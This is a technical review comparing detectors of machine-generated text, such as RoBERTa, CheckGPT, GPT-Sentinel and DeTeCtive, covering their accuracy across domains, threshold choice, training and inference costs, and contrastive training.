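RoBERTa had the highest AUROC in all four tests. DistilBERT and ELECTRA both beat BERT in all four, even though DistilBERT has half as many layers as BERT. The tables don't show the spread across repeated runs, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

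DeBERTa-v3 had the lowest score in every AUROC column, but it was trained differently from the other encoders. Low-precision arithmetic, which speeds up training, made it unstable, so the team used full precision, batches of 16 instead of 32, and a fixed warm-up of 500 updates, during which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. The other encoders spent 6% of their training on warm-up. If the team held out a tenth of the training texts for validation, as they describe, DeBERTa-v3 made about 1,290 updates on ELI5 and spent 39% of them warming up. Its poor in-domain result there (0.953) may be due more to this schedule than to the encoder.

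*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) compares BERT and DeBERTa-v3 detectors that received 30 hand-built measurements, such as readability scores, in addition to the text. The researchers trained both on HC3 Plus, which adds translations, summaries and paraphrases to HC3, and tested them on M4, a benchmark with several domains and generators. DeBERTa-v3 averaged 82.4% across M4's domains and BERT 81.9%, counting human and machine texts equally. Five runs of a tuned version of the DeBERTa-v3 detector had a standard deviation of 1.0 points, so the half-point gap is not evidence that either encoder is better.

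*G3Detector* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger difference between BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning the large versions of both on output from three older generators. BERT's accuracy was 77% to 81%, and RoBERTa's was 96% to 99.9%. The paper reports accuracy but not AUROC, so BERT may have ranked the texts well but had a badly placed threshold. The 2026 results show that a badly placed threshold can lower accuracy substantially.

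### Good ranking with a bad threshold

Fine-tuned on HC3 and tested on ELI5, RoBERTa had the highest AUROC of the five encoders, 0.974, but ranked fourth by accuracy. With the datasets swapped, its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.966, but its accuracy was 11 points higher.

The average scores show what happened. All the detectors in this table trained on HC3, and a score near 1 means "machine":

| Encoder | Mean score, HC3 human texts | Mean score, ELI5 human texts | Mean score, ELI5 machine texts |
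|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.193 | 0.232 | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa | 0.064 | 0.405 | 0.999 |
| DistilBERT | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.891 |
| ELECTRA | 0.273 | 0.277 | 0.973 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.223 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

DeBERTa-v3 gave Mistral's answers an average score of 0.9997, so it caught practically all of them. Half the test texts are human, which means that accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of human texts labelled correctly:

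0.573 = (1 + (1 − FPR)) / 2

The false positive rate is therefore about 85%. For RoBERTa, the same calculation gives about 41%.

AUROC does not reflect this failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a detector gives every human text 0.97 and every machine text 0.999. Its AUROC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it labels everything machine-written and is right half the time. DeBERTa-v3's scores on ELI5 followed this pattern less cleanly. Its cross-entropy loss was 4.05, while a detector that gave every text 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69.

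A higher threshold would fix much of the problem, but finding it requires labelled texts from the new source, or at least human-written ones. Even on texts from the training domain, 0.5 is often a poor threshold. Rehman and Islam found that the best threshold for their DeBERTa-v3 detector was 0.984, which cut the false positive rate from 4.3% to 2.3% and reduced the share of machine-written texts caught by only 0.7 percentage points, from 99.3% to 98.6%.

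A threshold chosen on one dataset can work poorly on another. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* set thresholds of 0.72 for a plain BERT detector and 0.76 for a RoBERTa one on held-out HC3 Plus data, then kept them fixed for a separate collection of 1.39 million texts. On that collection, BERT had an AUROC of 0.876 and an accuracy of 82.2%, while RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.807 and an accuracy of 52.7%. Because 74% of the texts are human-written, labelling every text human would have been more accurate than using RoBERTa.

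### A possible cause in the spacing

The benchmark paper attributes DeBERTa-v3's failure to overfitting to HC3's formal style. This is doubtful because 69% of the HC3 questions in the benchmark come from the same Reddit forum as the ELI5 set. The human answers in the two datasets should therefore be similar, yet RoBERTa's average score for them rose from 0.064 on HC3 to 0.405 on ELI5.

The average human score rose by 0.34 for RoBERTa and 0.63 for DeBERTa-v3, but by less than 0.04 for BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA. The extra spaces that Tian and colleagues found in HC3's human answers may explain the difference, because the tokenizers of RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 register a space before a full stop and those of the other three do not.

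One would expect this pattern if RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 had learned to treat the extra spaces as a sign of human writing and the ELI5 answers lacked them. The preprocessing described in the benchmark paper removes duplicate questions and matches lengths, but does not remove the spaces. Rerunning the test with normalized spacing would show whether the spaces caused the pattern.

The M4 results give the idea mixed support. RoBERTa correctly labelled 54% of the human Reddit texts, compared with 99% for BERT. On arXiv abstracts, RoBERTa scored 100% and BERT 59%, so stray spaces before punctuation cannot be the whole explanation.

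### Five unseen generators and rewritten text

The team also tested the HC3-trained detectors on answers from five open models: TinyLlama-1.1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. Each model wrote 200 answers per dataset, and none of the detectors had trained on text from these models.

On HC3 questions, RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five generators. ELECTRA did best on ELI5 questions, with AUROCs of 0.910 to 0.968, while DeBERTa-v3 fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, close to chance. Llama-2-13B was the easiest generator to detect overall and Qwen2.5-1.5B the hardest. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B on ELI5, RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.858, and a threshold that caught 95% of the machine answers also flagged 41% of the human ones.

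The team concluded that a change of domain hurts detection more than a change of generator. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but in this benchmark a change of domain also includes any difference in how the two sets of human answers were formatted.

They also expected detectors to struggle most with generators whose text was furthest from ChatGPT's, as measured by distances between DeBERTa-v3 embeddings. The correlations were in the opposite direction, between −0.30 and −0.44. The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT, and detector performance dropped most on their text. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at most.

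In the last test, Qwen2.5-1.5B rewrote 200 machine answers from each dataset to sound more human. Light rewriting raised AUROC in nine of ten combinations of detector and dataset, perhaps because the rewriter added machine-like patterns. The paper reports a rise in every case, but DistilBERT's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951 on HC3. Heavier rewriting hurt detection more. On HC3, RoBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.962 and DistilBERT's from 0.990 to 0.857. At a threshold of 0.5, DistilBERT caught 67.5% of the machine answers, down from 99.5%. Its six layers were apparently too few to detect the rewritten HC3 answers reliably, though they were enough for the originals.

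### Small models that match the encoders

The benchmark includes two much simpler detectors that equal RoBERTa on HC3.

One model is a small convolutional network with fewer than 5 million parameters and no pretraining. It turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers and applies pattern detectors to runs of two to five tokens. It keeps only the strongest match for each pattern in the text, and a small classifier turns those matches into a score. It cannot represent how a sentence relates to one three sentences earlier.

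The other detector uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, here 400. Its inputs are more than 60 measurements of the text, including readability scores, the frequency of stock phrases such as "it is worth noting", and how much predictability varies from sentence to sentence. The predictability figures come from GPT-2, so the detector depends on a pretrained model, though the trees themselves take little compute to train.

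Trained on HC3, they compare with RoBERTa as follows:

| Detector | AUROC, HC3 | Accuracy, HC3 | AUROC, ELI5 | Accuracy, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 96.8% | 0.974 | 79.7% |
| Convolutional network | 0.9995 | 99.2% | 0.830 | 71.2% |
| XGBoost | 0.9996 | 99.3% | 0.863 | 72.5% |

The small models may be more accurate on HC3 because their scores fall more accurately on either side of the decision threshold, rather than because they rank texts better. The convolutional network could also train for up to ten passes over the data, while the encoders trained for only one.

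A network that sees only runs of five tokens can rank HC3's texts almost perfectly, so the test does not require much understanding of language. Guo and colleagues' four-number baseline had already suggested this, and length matching did not change the result. Not every simple method does well, though, since a logistic regression on 22 basic measurements, such as sentence length and comma density, reached only 0.888.

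RoBERTa's advantage appears when the data change. Its AUROC on ELI5 is 0.11 to 0.14 higher than the small models'. The small models also make the opposite kind of error from RoBERTa. XGBoost gave human ELI5 answers an average score of 0.07 and Mistral's answers 0.50, so it flagged few human answers but missed about half of the machine text. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false accusations might prefer XGBoost despite its lower AUROC, because RoBERTa's false positive rate is 41%.

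### GPT-Sentinel and rephrased text

HC3 contains answers that people and ChatGPT wrote independently. In *GPT-Sentinel*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023) built a dataset that pairs human and machine versions of the same content. They took web pages from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection that predates ChatGPT, and asked the model behind ChatGPT to "Rephrase the following paragraph by paragraph". This produced 29,395 rephrasings.

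ChatGPT used curly quotation marks where the originals had straight ones, and put a single blank line between paragraphs where the originals had up to five. The team removed both differences before training. They then compared two detectors:

- **T5** is a Google model that reads a text and writes another. The team fine-tuned it to answer "positive" for ChatGPT and "negative" for a person.
- **RoBERTa** kept its pretrained weights, and the team trained only a small network on top of it.

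| | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, cleaned text | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| False positive rate, cleaned text | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Accuracy, original formatting | 97.6% | 88.3% |
| False positive rate, original formatting | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy, GPT-2 text | 48.7% | 46.6% |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of over 97% for both models, but only T5 reached it. The comparison doesn't show that T5 is the better starting point, because training could adjust all of T5's weights but not all of RoBERTa's. RoBERTa may have had an unusual advantage, since its pretraining data included OpenWebText and so probably many of the human-written pages used in the comparison. Nobody has measured whether that helped.

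The T5 detector missed 97% of GPT-2's output, and the RoBERTa detector missed 90%. GPT-2 wrote that text freely instead of rephrasing an article, so the detectors may have failed because of the different generator, the different task, or both.

Rephrased text seems harder for simple models. Rehman and Islam extended the dataset with rephrasings by LLaMA and Claude. A logistic regression on weighted word counts classified 86.3% of the test texts correctly, compared with 97.5% for a fine-tuned six-layer DeBERTa-v3-small. They did not try a convolutional network or XGBoost, which might have narrowed the gap. They also report 95.3% for a RoBERTa-Sentinel baseline. If that baseline kept its encoder fixed, as the original RoBERTa-Sentinel did, DeBERTa's lead over it could come from full fine-tuning rather than from its attention mechanism.

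In a separate experiment, Rehman and Islam trained DeBERTa on rephrasings by GPT-3.5 and LLaMA only, and it detected all of Claude's, with a false positive rate of 3.1%. Perfect recall on an unseen generator is suspicious, and punctuation may partly explain it. The human pages had gone through GPT-Sentinel's cleaning, which converted curly quotation marks and similar characters to plain ones, but they left the LLaMA and Claude texts almost raw, so curly quotation marks could appear only in machine text. A detector that had learned this from LLaMA's rephrasings could have used it to recognize many of Claude's.

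## Frozen encoders and the cost of training and running detectors

The University of Kansas's CheckGPT uses a frozen encoder, like GPT-Sentinel's RoBERTa detector, but it exceeds 99% accuracy on its own test data. Each pass over its training data takes about a ninth as long as when fine-tuning RoBERTa. Those times exclude the encoder's computation, however, and freezing the encoder does not make the finished detector run faster.

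### What takes time and memory

Most of the work in a forward pass, the run of a text through the encoder's layers, is multiplication. A layer of BERT or RoBERTa that processes *n* tokens with vectors of length *d* needs about this many multiplications:

12*nd*² + 2*n*²*d*

The first term comes from steps that transform each token's vector separately. The second comes from attention, which compares every token with every other, so it quadruples when a text doubles in length. For RoBERTa-base the two terms become equal at 4,608 tokens. At the encoder's limit of 512 tokens, attention's term is only 10% of the total, so doubling the length roughly doubles the work:

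| Encoder | Billions of multiplications, 256 tokens | Billions of multiplications, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 11 | 24 |
| BERT-base, RoBERTa-base | 23 | 48 |
| RoBERTa-large | 81 | 168 |

The squared growth matters sooner for memory. RoBERTa-base computes 12 sets of attention scores in each of its 12 layers, and standard training code keeps them all until the backward pass, which computes the gradients. A batch of 32 full-length texts produces 1.2 billion scores, which take up 4.8 gigabytes at four bytes each.

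The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because the program computes gradients for each layer's inputs as well as its weights. It needs the input gradients to continue to the layer below. A training step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Training also stores four numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and AdamW's two running averages. For RoBERTa-large, these take up 5.7 gigabytes.

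Freezing the encoder saves time and memory during training because the program skips the encoder's backward pass and stores no gradients or optimizer averages for its weights. Using fewer layers also saves time. Gunawan's Indonesian student thesis, *Implementasi Model RoBERTa*, compared RoBERTa with its six-layer version, DistilRoBERTa, on text from GPT-3.5. DistilRoBERTa trained in about half the time, and its accuracy was 1% to 2% lower.

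### The GPABench2 corpus

Training a detector also requires labelled text. Liu, Yao and colleagues built both CheckGPT and its corpus, GPABench2, for *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (posted June 2023, revised March 2024).

They started with 150,000 research paper abstracts, 50,000 each from computer science, physics, and the humanities and social sciences. For computer science and physics, they used only papers from 2019 or earlier, before GPT-3 existed. They mention no such cutoff for the humanities and social sciences, so some of those "human" abstracts may contain machine text.

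They then gave the model behind ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo, three tasks:

- write an abstract from the paper's title alone
- complete an abstract from its first half, with the detector judging only the new second half
- polish a whole human abstract

Each task had four prompts, from a plain request to detailed instructions. This produced 1.8 million machine-written abstracts. Ten more elaborate prompting techniques added 435,000 for testing. With the human-written abstracts, the total is 2.385 million, although the paper's abstract gives over 2.8 million.

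Collecting the 1.8 million machine-written abstracts took three months, at a price of 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens. If a request and its reply averaged 500 tokens together, the full set cost about $1,800, and the 40,000 machine texts used to train a single CheckGPT detector cost about $40. Machine text was therefore cheap, at least for abstracts, and the human-written abstracts were free because they were already public.

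People were poor at labelling abstracts from the corpus. A group of 155 faculty members, researchers and students labelled three each and were right 48.8% of the time. Another 87 people, who first saw three labelled pairs, were right 61.7% of the time.

### How CheckGPT works

CheckGPT uses the vectors that RoBERTa-large produces for all the tokens, while a plain classification head uses only the vector for the first token.

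The vectors go into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes tokens in order and updates a running memory at each one. Learned gates control how much old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add. This LSTM runs through the text in both directions, with a memory of 256 numbers for each direction, and a second LSTM processes its outputs.

After each LSTM, an attention layer gives every token a weight and adds the weighted outputs into one vector for the whole text. A final layer converts the two vectors into probabilities for "human" and "ChatGPT". Training adjusts 4.21 million parameters, compared with the 355 million in RoBERTa-large. Nearly all of the adjusted parameters are in the LSTMs, with about 2.6 million in the first and about 1.6 million in the second.

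Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of field, task and prompt. Each detector trained on 40,000 human and 40,000 machine abstracts, and the team tested it on 20,000 others:

| Task | Accuracy across fields and prompts |
|---|---|
| Written from a title | 99.96% to 100% |
| Completed from the first half | 99.54% to 99.78% |
| Polished | 99.28% to 99.65% |

A single detector trained on all fields, tasks and prompts did almost as well on in-domain tests. It caught at least 99.5% of the machine abstracts in every group and wrongly flagged at most 0.9% of the human ones.

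### Which parts of the design matter

The team also replaced parts of CheckGPT and measured the accuracy again. The first two rows below change the source of the vectors, and the next four change the classifier on top of RoBERTa-large:

| Vectors | Classifier | Trained parameters | Written | Completed | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | CheckGPT's | not given | 99.77% | 98.34% | 95.90% |
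| BERT | CheckGPT's | not given | 99.90% | 99.28% | 97.81% |
| RoBERTa-large | Standard RoBERTa head | 1.05 million | 99.80% | 97.70% | 94.08% |
| RoBERTa-large | Average of all token vectors, then a small network | 1.05 million | 99.87% | 98.62% | 95.93% |
| RoBERTa-large | Convolutional network | 3.33 million | 99.80% | 98.47% | 96.49% |
| RoBERTa-large | LSTMs without attention | 4.21 million | 99.91% | 99.54% | 98.92% |
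| RoBERTa-large | CheckGPT's | 4.21 million | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.39% |

GloVe, an older set of word vectors, gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. On abstracts that ChatGPT wrote from a title, it comes within 0.21 points of RoBERTa-large, so the 355-million-parameter encoder is hardly needed. The encoder matters more on abstracts that ChatGPT polished, where it cuts the error rate from 4.1% to 0.6%.

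The standard RoBERTa head did worst on polished text, with an error rate almost ten times CheckGPT's. It relies on the first token's vector, which RoBERTa's pretraining does not train directly and cannot improve while the encoder is frozen. Averaging all the token vectors instead gains almost two points with no extra parameters. The choice of head therefore matters more when the encoder is frozen.

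CheckGPT also beat fully fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On polished abstracts, their F1 scores ranged from 0.956 to 0.993, while CheckGPT's ranged from 0.993 to 0.994. This is weak evidence that freezing improves accuracy, because CheckGPT had a more elaborate head and probably a bigger encoder than the fine-tuned RoBERTa. That RoBERTa was probably the base version, since the paper describes the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 as larger than the other models, and RoBERTa-large has the same number of parameters as that GPT-2.

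### Ready-made detectors on the same abstracts

The team also tried existing detectors without any further training. These included the RoBERTa detector that Guo and colleagues trained on HC3 and OpenAI's detector for GPT-2. The F1 ranges below cover the three fields, using the simplest of the four prompts:

| Detector | Written | Completed | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 RoBERTa | 0.710–0.795 | 0.726–0.786 | 0.722–0.805 |
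| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.072–0.110 | 0.159–0.219 | 0.072–0.113 |
| CheckGPT | 0.999–1.000 | 0.995–0.996 | 0.993–0.994 |

The HC3 detector's scores are worse than they look, because labelling every text "machine" gives an F1 of 0.667 when half the texts are human. OpenAI's detector had the opposite problem and labelled most machine abstracts human. Its F1 of 0.219 on balanced data means it caught at most a quarter of them.

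OpenAI also ran a web classifier in 2023, and took it offline that July because of its low accuracy. On samples of 300 pairs per group, it identified 63% to 81% of the abstracts that ChatGPT had written from a title, but only 4% to 6% of those that ChatGPT had polished. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with CheckGPT is unequal because the other tools were not built for academic abstracts.

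### CheckGPT on other kinds of text

CheckGPT transferred well between fields, with an F1 of at least 0.978 when trained on one field and tested on another with the same task. Changing the task lowered performance more. On one set of polished abstracts, detectors trained on abstracts written from a title scored only 0.43 to 0.59. Detectors trained on polished abstracts did well on the other two tasks, perhaps because they had to learn subtler cues.

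The team then tested CheckGPT on 15 sets of text from other researchers' datasets. Without any tuning, F1 was above 0.95 on nine of them and above 0.9 on two more. It did poorly on the other four, which were wikiHow guides and three sets of short answers. They tried to fix this first by retraining only the final layer on 150 samples, and then by retraining the whole head on each dataset's full training set:

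| Test set | No tuning | Final layer, 150 samples | Whole head, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| wikiHow guides | 0.767 | 0.899 | 0.998 |
| Answers about stories (NarrativeQA) | 0.398 | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| Answers about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) | 0.407 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| Answers to trick questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.817 | 0.919 | 1.000 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to wikiHow's informal instructions and to the short answers, many only one or two words long. The recovery with 150 samples is useful in practice. The perfect scores are less convincing as evidence of authorship detection, since one or two words can hardly reveal who wrote them. A difference in length or format between the human and ChatGPT answers more likely explains the scores.

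False positives also rose on some new text. CheckGPT wrongly flagged 19% of human-written Wikipedia introductions in two of the three tasks. Retraining the final layer on 100 samples cut the rate to 0.8% in one task and 6% in the other.

CheckGPT caught 96% to 99.95% of abstracts written by GPT-4, a newer generator, depending on the task. When the team removed or replaced 76 words and phrases typical of ChatGPT, the detector caught only 70% to 93% of the edited abstracts.

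The paper argues that freezing RoBERTa helps transfer because the model keeps what it learned from broad pretraining. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. In the comparison on outside datasets, the fully fine-tuned models had been trained on those same datasets, so the paper has no result for how well a RoBERTa fully fine-tuned on GPABench2 would transfer.

### Training times and what they leave out

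Training CheckGPT took about 120 seconds per epoch, or pass over the training data. Fine-tuning took 1,049 seconds per epoch for RoBERTa and 548 for DistilBERT.

The training times for RoBERTa and CheckGPT were probably measured on different hardware. Liu and colleagues state that they ran all experiments on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, but elsewhere they report that fine-tuning BERT or RoBERTa took over 1,000 seconds on a 4090, a much faster card. If RoBERTa's time of 1,049 seconds came from the 4090, fine-tuning it would have taken even longer on CheckGPT's card.

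The bigger omission, which favours CheckGPT, is the time needed to compute RoBERTa's vectors. The team's instructions in its code repository, *CheckGPT-v2* (account name liuzey), are to compute these vectors and save them to disk before training, so the 120 seconds cover only the head.

The encoding time can be estimated from the team's test speed of about 0.03 seconds per text. At that speed, encoding the 80,000 training abstracts takes 40 minutes, once. Adding it to the reported times gives:

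| Epochs | CheckGPT, with encoding | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 46 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 10 | 60 minutes | 175 minutes |

These are rough figures, because the GPUs probably differed and encoding many texts at once would be faster. Still, freezing the encoder may save little time for one detector trained for the usual two or three epochs. It saves much more when someone reuses the vectors, as the team did when it trained dozens of detectors and compared several heads.

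Saving the vectors takes a lot of disk space. According to *CheckGPT-v2*, 50,000 texts fill about 52 gigabytes, and the whole corpus would need about 2.2 terabytes. The 52 gigabytes match 512 vectors of 1,024 numbers per text at two bytes per number, which suggests that the code pads every abstract to the full 512 tokens. Saving one summary vector per text, which is enough for a simple classifier such as logistic regression, would take about 0.1 gigabytes per 50,000 texts.

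The saving in graphics memory is clearer. The code page recommends 6 gigabytes for training CheckGPT and 11 for the other models in the benchmark.

### Running a finished detector

At 0.03 seconds each, a million texts take about 8.3 hours on one GPU. Liu and colleagues ran CheckGPT on about 450,000 computer science abstracts posted to arXiv between 2016 and 2023, which would take just under four hours at that speed. CheckGPT flagged 1.1% of the abstracts posted before GPT-3's release and 26.1% of those from December 2023.

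Freezing the encoder does not reduce the time needed to classify a new text. Training can reuse saved vectors because the same abstracts return in every epoch, but a new text has to pass through all 24 layers before the head can classify it. The head takes very little of that time, since even training it took only 0.0015 seconds per text, including the backward pass, which is 5% of the 0.03 seconds needed to test a text.

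A fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large would therefore run at about the same speed as CheckGPT. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-base would be faster, since it needs less than a third of the multiplications. Freezing does help at this stage if several classifiers share one encoder, because they need only one forward pass in total, while an ensemble of separately fine-tuned encoders needs a pass through each.

Reported speeds also depend on the software. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* reports 45 to 55 seconds per 1,000 texts on an RTX 4090, or 13 to 15 hours per million. That is slower than CheckGPT, despite the faster card. It is also slower than the Kansas team's fine-tuning of RoBERTa, which took 0.013 seconds per text including the backward pass, assuming an epoch of 80,000 texts. This is probably because training handles many texts at once, while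 tests often handle them one at a time.

### Encoders against larger language models

Detectors that score how predictable a text is usually need a much larger model. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) measured several of them on 200 texts with an RTX A6000 card. All used Falcon-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, and some also used a second version of it tuned to follow instructions. The last column converts each speed to hours per million texts:

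| Detector | Graphics memory | Seconds per text | Hours per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckGPT, on a 2080 Ti | 2 GB (recommended) | 0.03 | 8 |
| Log-likelihood, one Falcon model | 14.2 GB | 0.113 | 31 |
| CPD, one Falcon model | 15.8 GB | 0.176 | 49 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, two Falcon models | 28.2 GB | 0.233 | 65 |
| Binoculars, two Falcon models | 28.2 GB | 0.234 | 65 |
| Lastde++, two Falcon models | 28.2 GB | 0.306 | 85 |

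Weights take up most of the memory. Seven billion parameters at two bytes each take 14 gigabytes, and a second model doubles that. RoBERTa-large takes 1.4 gigabytes even at four bytes per weight. The times are harder to compare because the GPUs and texts differ and the Falcon detectors accept up to 1,024 tokens, but the four- to tenfold gap is still too large to dismiss.

Among the Falcon detectors, more computation did not always give better results. CPD, the paper's own method, compares each token's probability given all the preceding text with its probability given only the previous token. On 936 human drafts and 936 machine texts, it had an AUROC of 0.935. Binoculars, which uses nearly twice the memory, scored 0.459, below chance.

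None of these papers measured energy use, but the graphics cards' maximum rated power gives a rough estimate. A 2080 Ti draws about 250 watts, so CheckGPT would use about 2 kilowatt-hours per million texts. At the A6000's 300 watts, the Falcon detectors would use between 9 and 26 kilowatt-hours for the same number of texts. These estimates exclude the power used by the rest of the computer.

The Falcon detectors require more computation but need few or no labelled texts, and a small added component can be trained quickly. In *AdaDetectGPT* (2025), this training typically took no more than a minute, which is nearly negligible compared with the time needed to run the language model. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* reports that simple classifiers on a frozen Llama-3-8B come close to their best scores with only 10 to 100 labelled texts. But every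 text must pass through Llama-3-8B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large.

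## Contrastive training

Plain fine-tuning only trains an encoder to put each text on the correct side of a boundary. Contrastive training also trains it to pull the embeddings of related texts together and push those of unrelated texts apart. Several detectors from 2023 to 2025 used it in the hope of learning writing style, which might carry over to new generators and domains. Their developers reported large gains over earlier detectors, but few of their experiments isolate the effect of contrastive training, and a plain RoBERTa later matched or beat one of these detectors on new kinds of text.

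### The contrastive loss

Each text in a training batch takes a turn as the anchor. Texts in the batch that should resemble it, such as those by the same author, are its positives, and texts that should not are its negatives. The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

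Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, built a detector on a loss that uses these similarities. Despite the matching names, this is not the team that built HC3. If an anchor's positives have an average similarity of *s̄* and its negatives have similarities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its loss is:

*L* = −log [ exp(*s̄*/*τ*) / (exp(*s̄*/*τ*) + Σ exp(*s*ₖ/*τ*)) ]

Here *τ* is the temperature, a constant that the researchers choose.

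Suppose an anchor has two positives with similarities 0.8 and 0.6, two negatives with similarities 0.3 and 0.1, and a temperature of 0.5. The positives average 0.7, and exp(0.7/0.5) is 4.06. The negatives give exp(0.3/0.5) = 1.82 and exp(0.1/0.5) = 1.22. Dividing 4.06 by the sum of all three values, 7.10, gives 0.57, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, about 0.56. If training raised the positives' average similarity to 0.9 and lowered the negatives' similarities to 0 and −0.2, the loss would fall to 0.24.

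The temperature controls how much the loss concentrates on the negatives closest to the anchor. In the example, the negative at 0.3 receives 60% of the total push away from the anchor and the negative at 0.1 receives 40%. At a temperature of 0.1, the shares would be 88% and 12%. The positives all receive the same pull, because the formula averages their similarities before applying the exponential.

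### Four levels of similarity

DeTeCtive treats each language model as an author with its own style, and assumes that models from the same company write more alike than models from different companies. It therefore trains the encoder to rank texts by similarity. For example, a text by GPT-3.5 should be most similar to other texts by GPT-3.5, then to texts by other OpenAI models, then to texts by other companies' models, and least similar to human writing.

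Four contrastive terms enforce this order:

| Anchor | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Other human texts | All machine texts |
| Machine text | Texts by the same model | All other texts |
| Machine text | Texts by other models in the same family | Texts by other families, human texts |
| Machine text | Texts by other families | Human texts |

The first term has a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, so a human anchor counts as much as a machine anchor. The team also attached a small classifier to the encoder and added its cross-entropy loss to the training objective.

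The second term needs several texts by the same generator in each batch. The main training set has 27 generators, and about 71% of its texts are machine-written. If the generators were equally common, a batch of 32 would contain less than one text per generator on average. The team trained on eight graphics cards with 32 texts on each, which gives about seven per generator if the program compares texts across all the cards.

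Training ran for 50 passes over 332,000 texts, which meant processing 16.6 million texts in total. Plain fine-tuning usually takes one to three passes, and three passes over the same data would process about 1 million.

### Classification by nearest neighbours

DeTeCtive labels new texts using *k*-nearest neighbours instead of its classifier. After training, it encodes every training text and stores the embeddings in a database with their labels. To classify a new text, it finds the stored embeddings most similar to the new one and takes a vote among their labels.

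The database is small by current standards. With RoBERTa-base, 332,000 embeddings of 768 numbers take up about 1 gigabyte at four bytes per number.

This design also lets the detector adapt without retraining. Someone with labelled texts from a new domain can encode them with the existing encoder and add them to the database. Suppose a new human-written short story lands nearest to machine-written texts because the database has no human stories. Adding human stories may give it neighbours with the correct label, but only if the encoder already separates human stories from machine-written ones.

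### DeTeCtive's results

The main test used a benchmark with ten domains that the team calls Deepfake and later work calls MAGE. The score is average recall, the mean of the share of human texts and the share of machine texts that the detector labels correctly, so chance is 50%. The team trained eleven encoders with its method, including these:

| Encoder | Parameters | Before training | After training |
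|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 77.43 | 94.53 |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 75.65 | 95.32 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 77.91 | 95.04 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 66.44 | 96.15 |
| FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 66.37 | 95.52 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 750 million | 67.46 | 96.53 |

The team used SimCSE-RoBERTa, a RoBERTa that had already had contrastive training on general text, in all its other experiments. All eleven encoders ended up between 93.95 and 96.53, so the choice of encoder matters little here. They gained 17 to 31 points, but the "before" scores come from encoders with no training in detection, so any reasonable training would have produced a large gain.

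The comparison with other trained detectors is more informative. On the same data, a plain RoBERTa classifier scored 87.30, and the runner-up, a detector built on T5, scored 93.49. On TuringBench, a collection of news articles by 19 older generators, plain RoBERTa scored 99.59 and DeTeCtive scored 99.74, so that benchmark can hardly distinguish between strong detectors.

The team then tested transfer by leaving one of seven generator families out of the training data, or one of the ten domains, and repeating this for each. The comparison detector was Longformer, a relative of RoBERTa that can read 4,096 tokens:

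| | Longformer | DeTeCtive | DeTeCtive with added texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen models, average recall | 86.61 | 92.19 | 93.03 |
| Unseen domains, average recall | 68.40 | 82.60 | 89.63 |
| Unseen domains, human texts only | 38.05 | 68.22 | 84.09 |
| Unseen domains, machine texts only | 98.75 | 96.99 | 95.17 |

DeTeCtive outscores Longformer by 5.58 points on unseen models and 14.20 points on unseen domains. Adding texts to the database raises DeTeCtive's scores by another 0.84 and 7.03 points, respectively.

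Nearly all of DeTeCtive's errors on unseen domains were false positives. It labelled 32% of the human texts as machine-written. The rate was 6% on posts from the forum Change My View, 50% on XSum, a news dataset, and 77% on short stories from the ROC corpus. With added texts, the average was still 16%, which is far too high to justify accusing a writer of using ChatGPT.

When tested on model families absent from its training data, DeTeCtive had its lowest detection rate, 76%, on text from OpenAI's models, which include GPT-3.5. It detected 80% of the text from FLAN-T5 and at least 93% from each of the other five families.

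To get the adaptation scores in the table, the team added all the labelled training texts from the missing domain, about 33,000 on average. They report that a modest amount already helps considerably on unseen domains. They did not compare this method with fine-tuning a plain detector on the same texts, the obvious alternative for anyone who has the labels.

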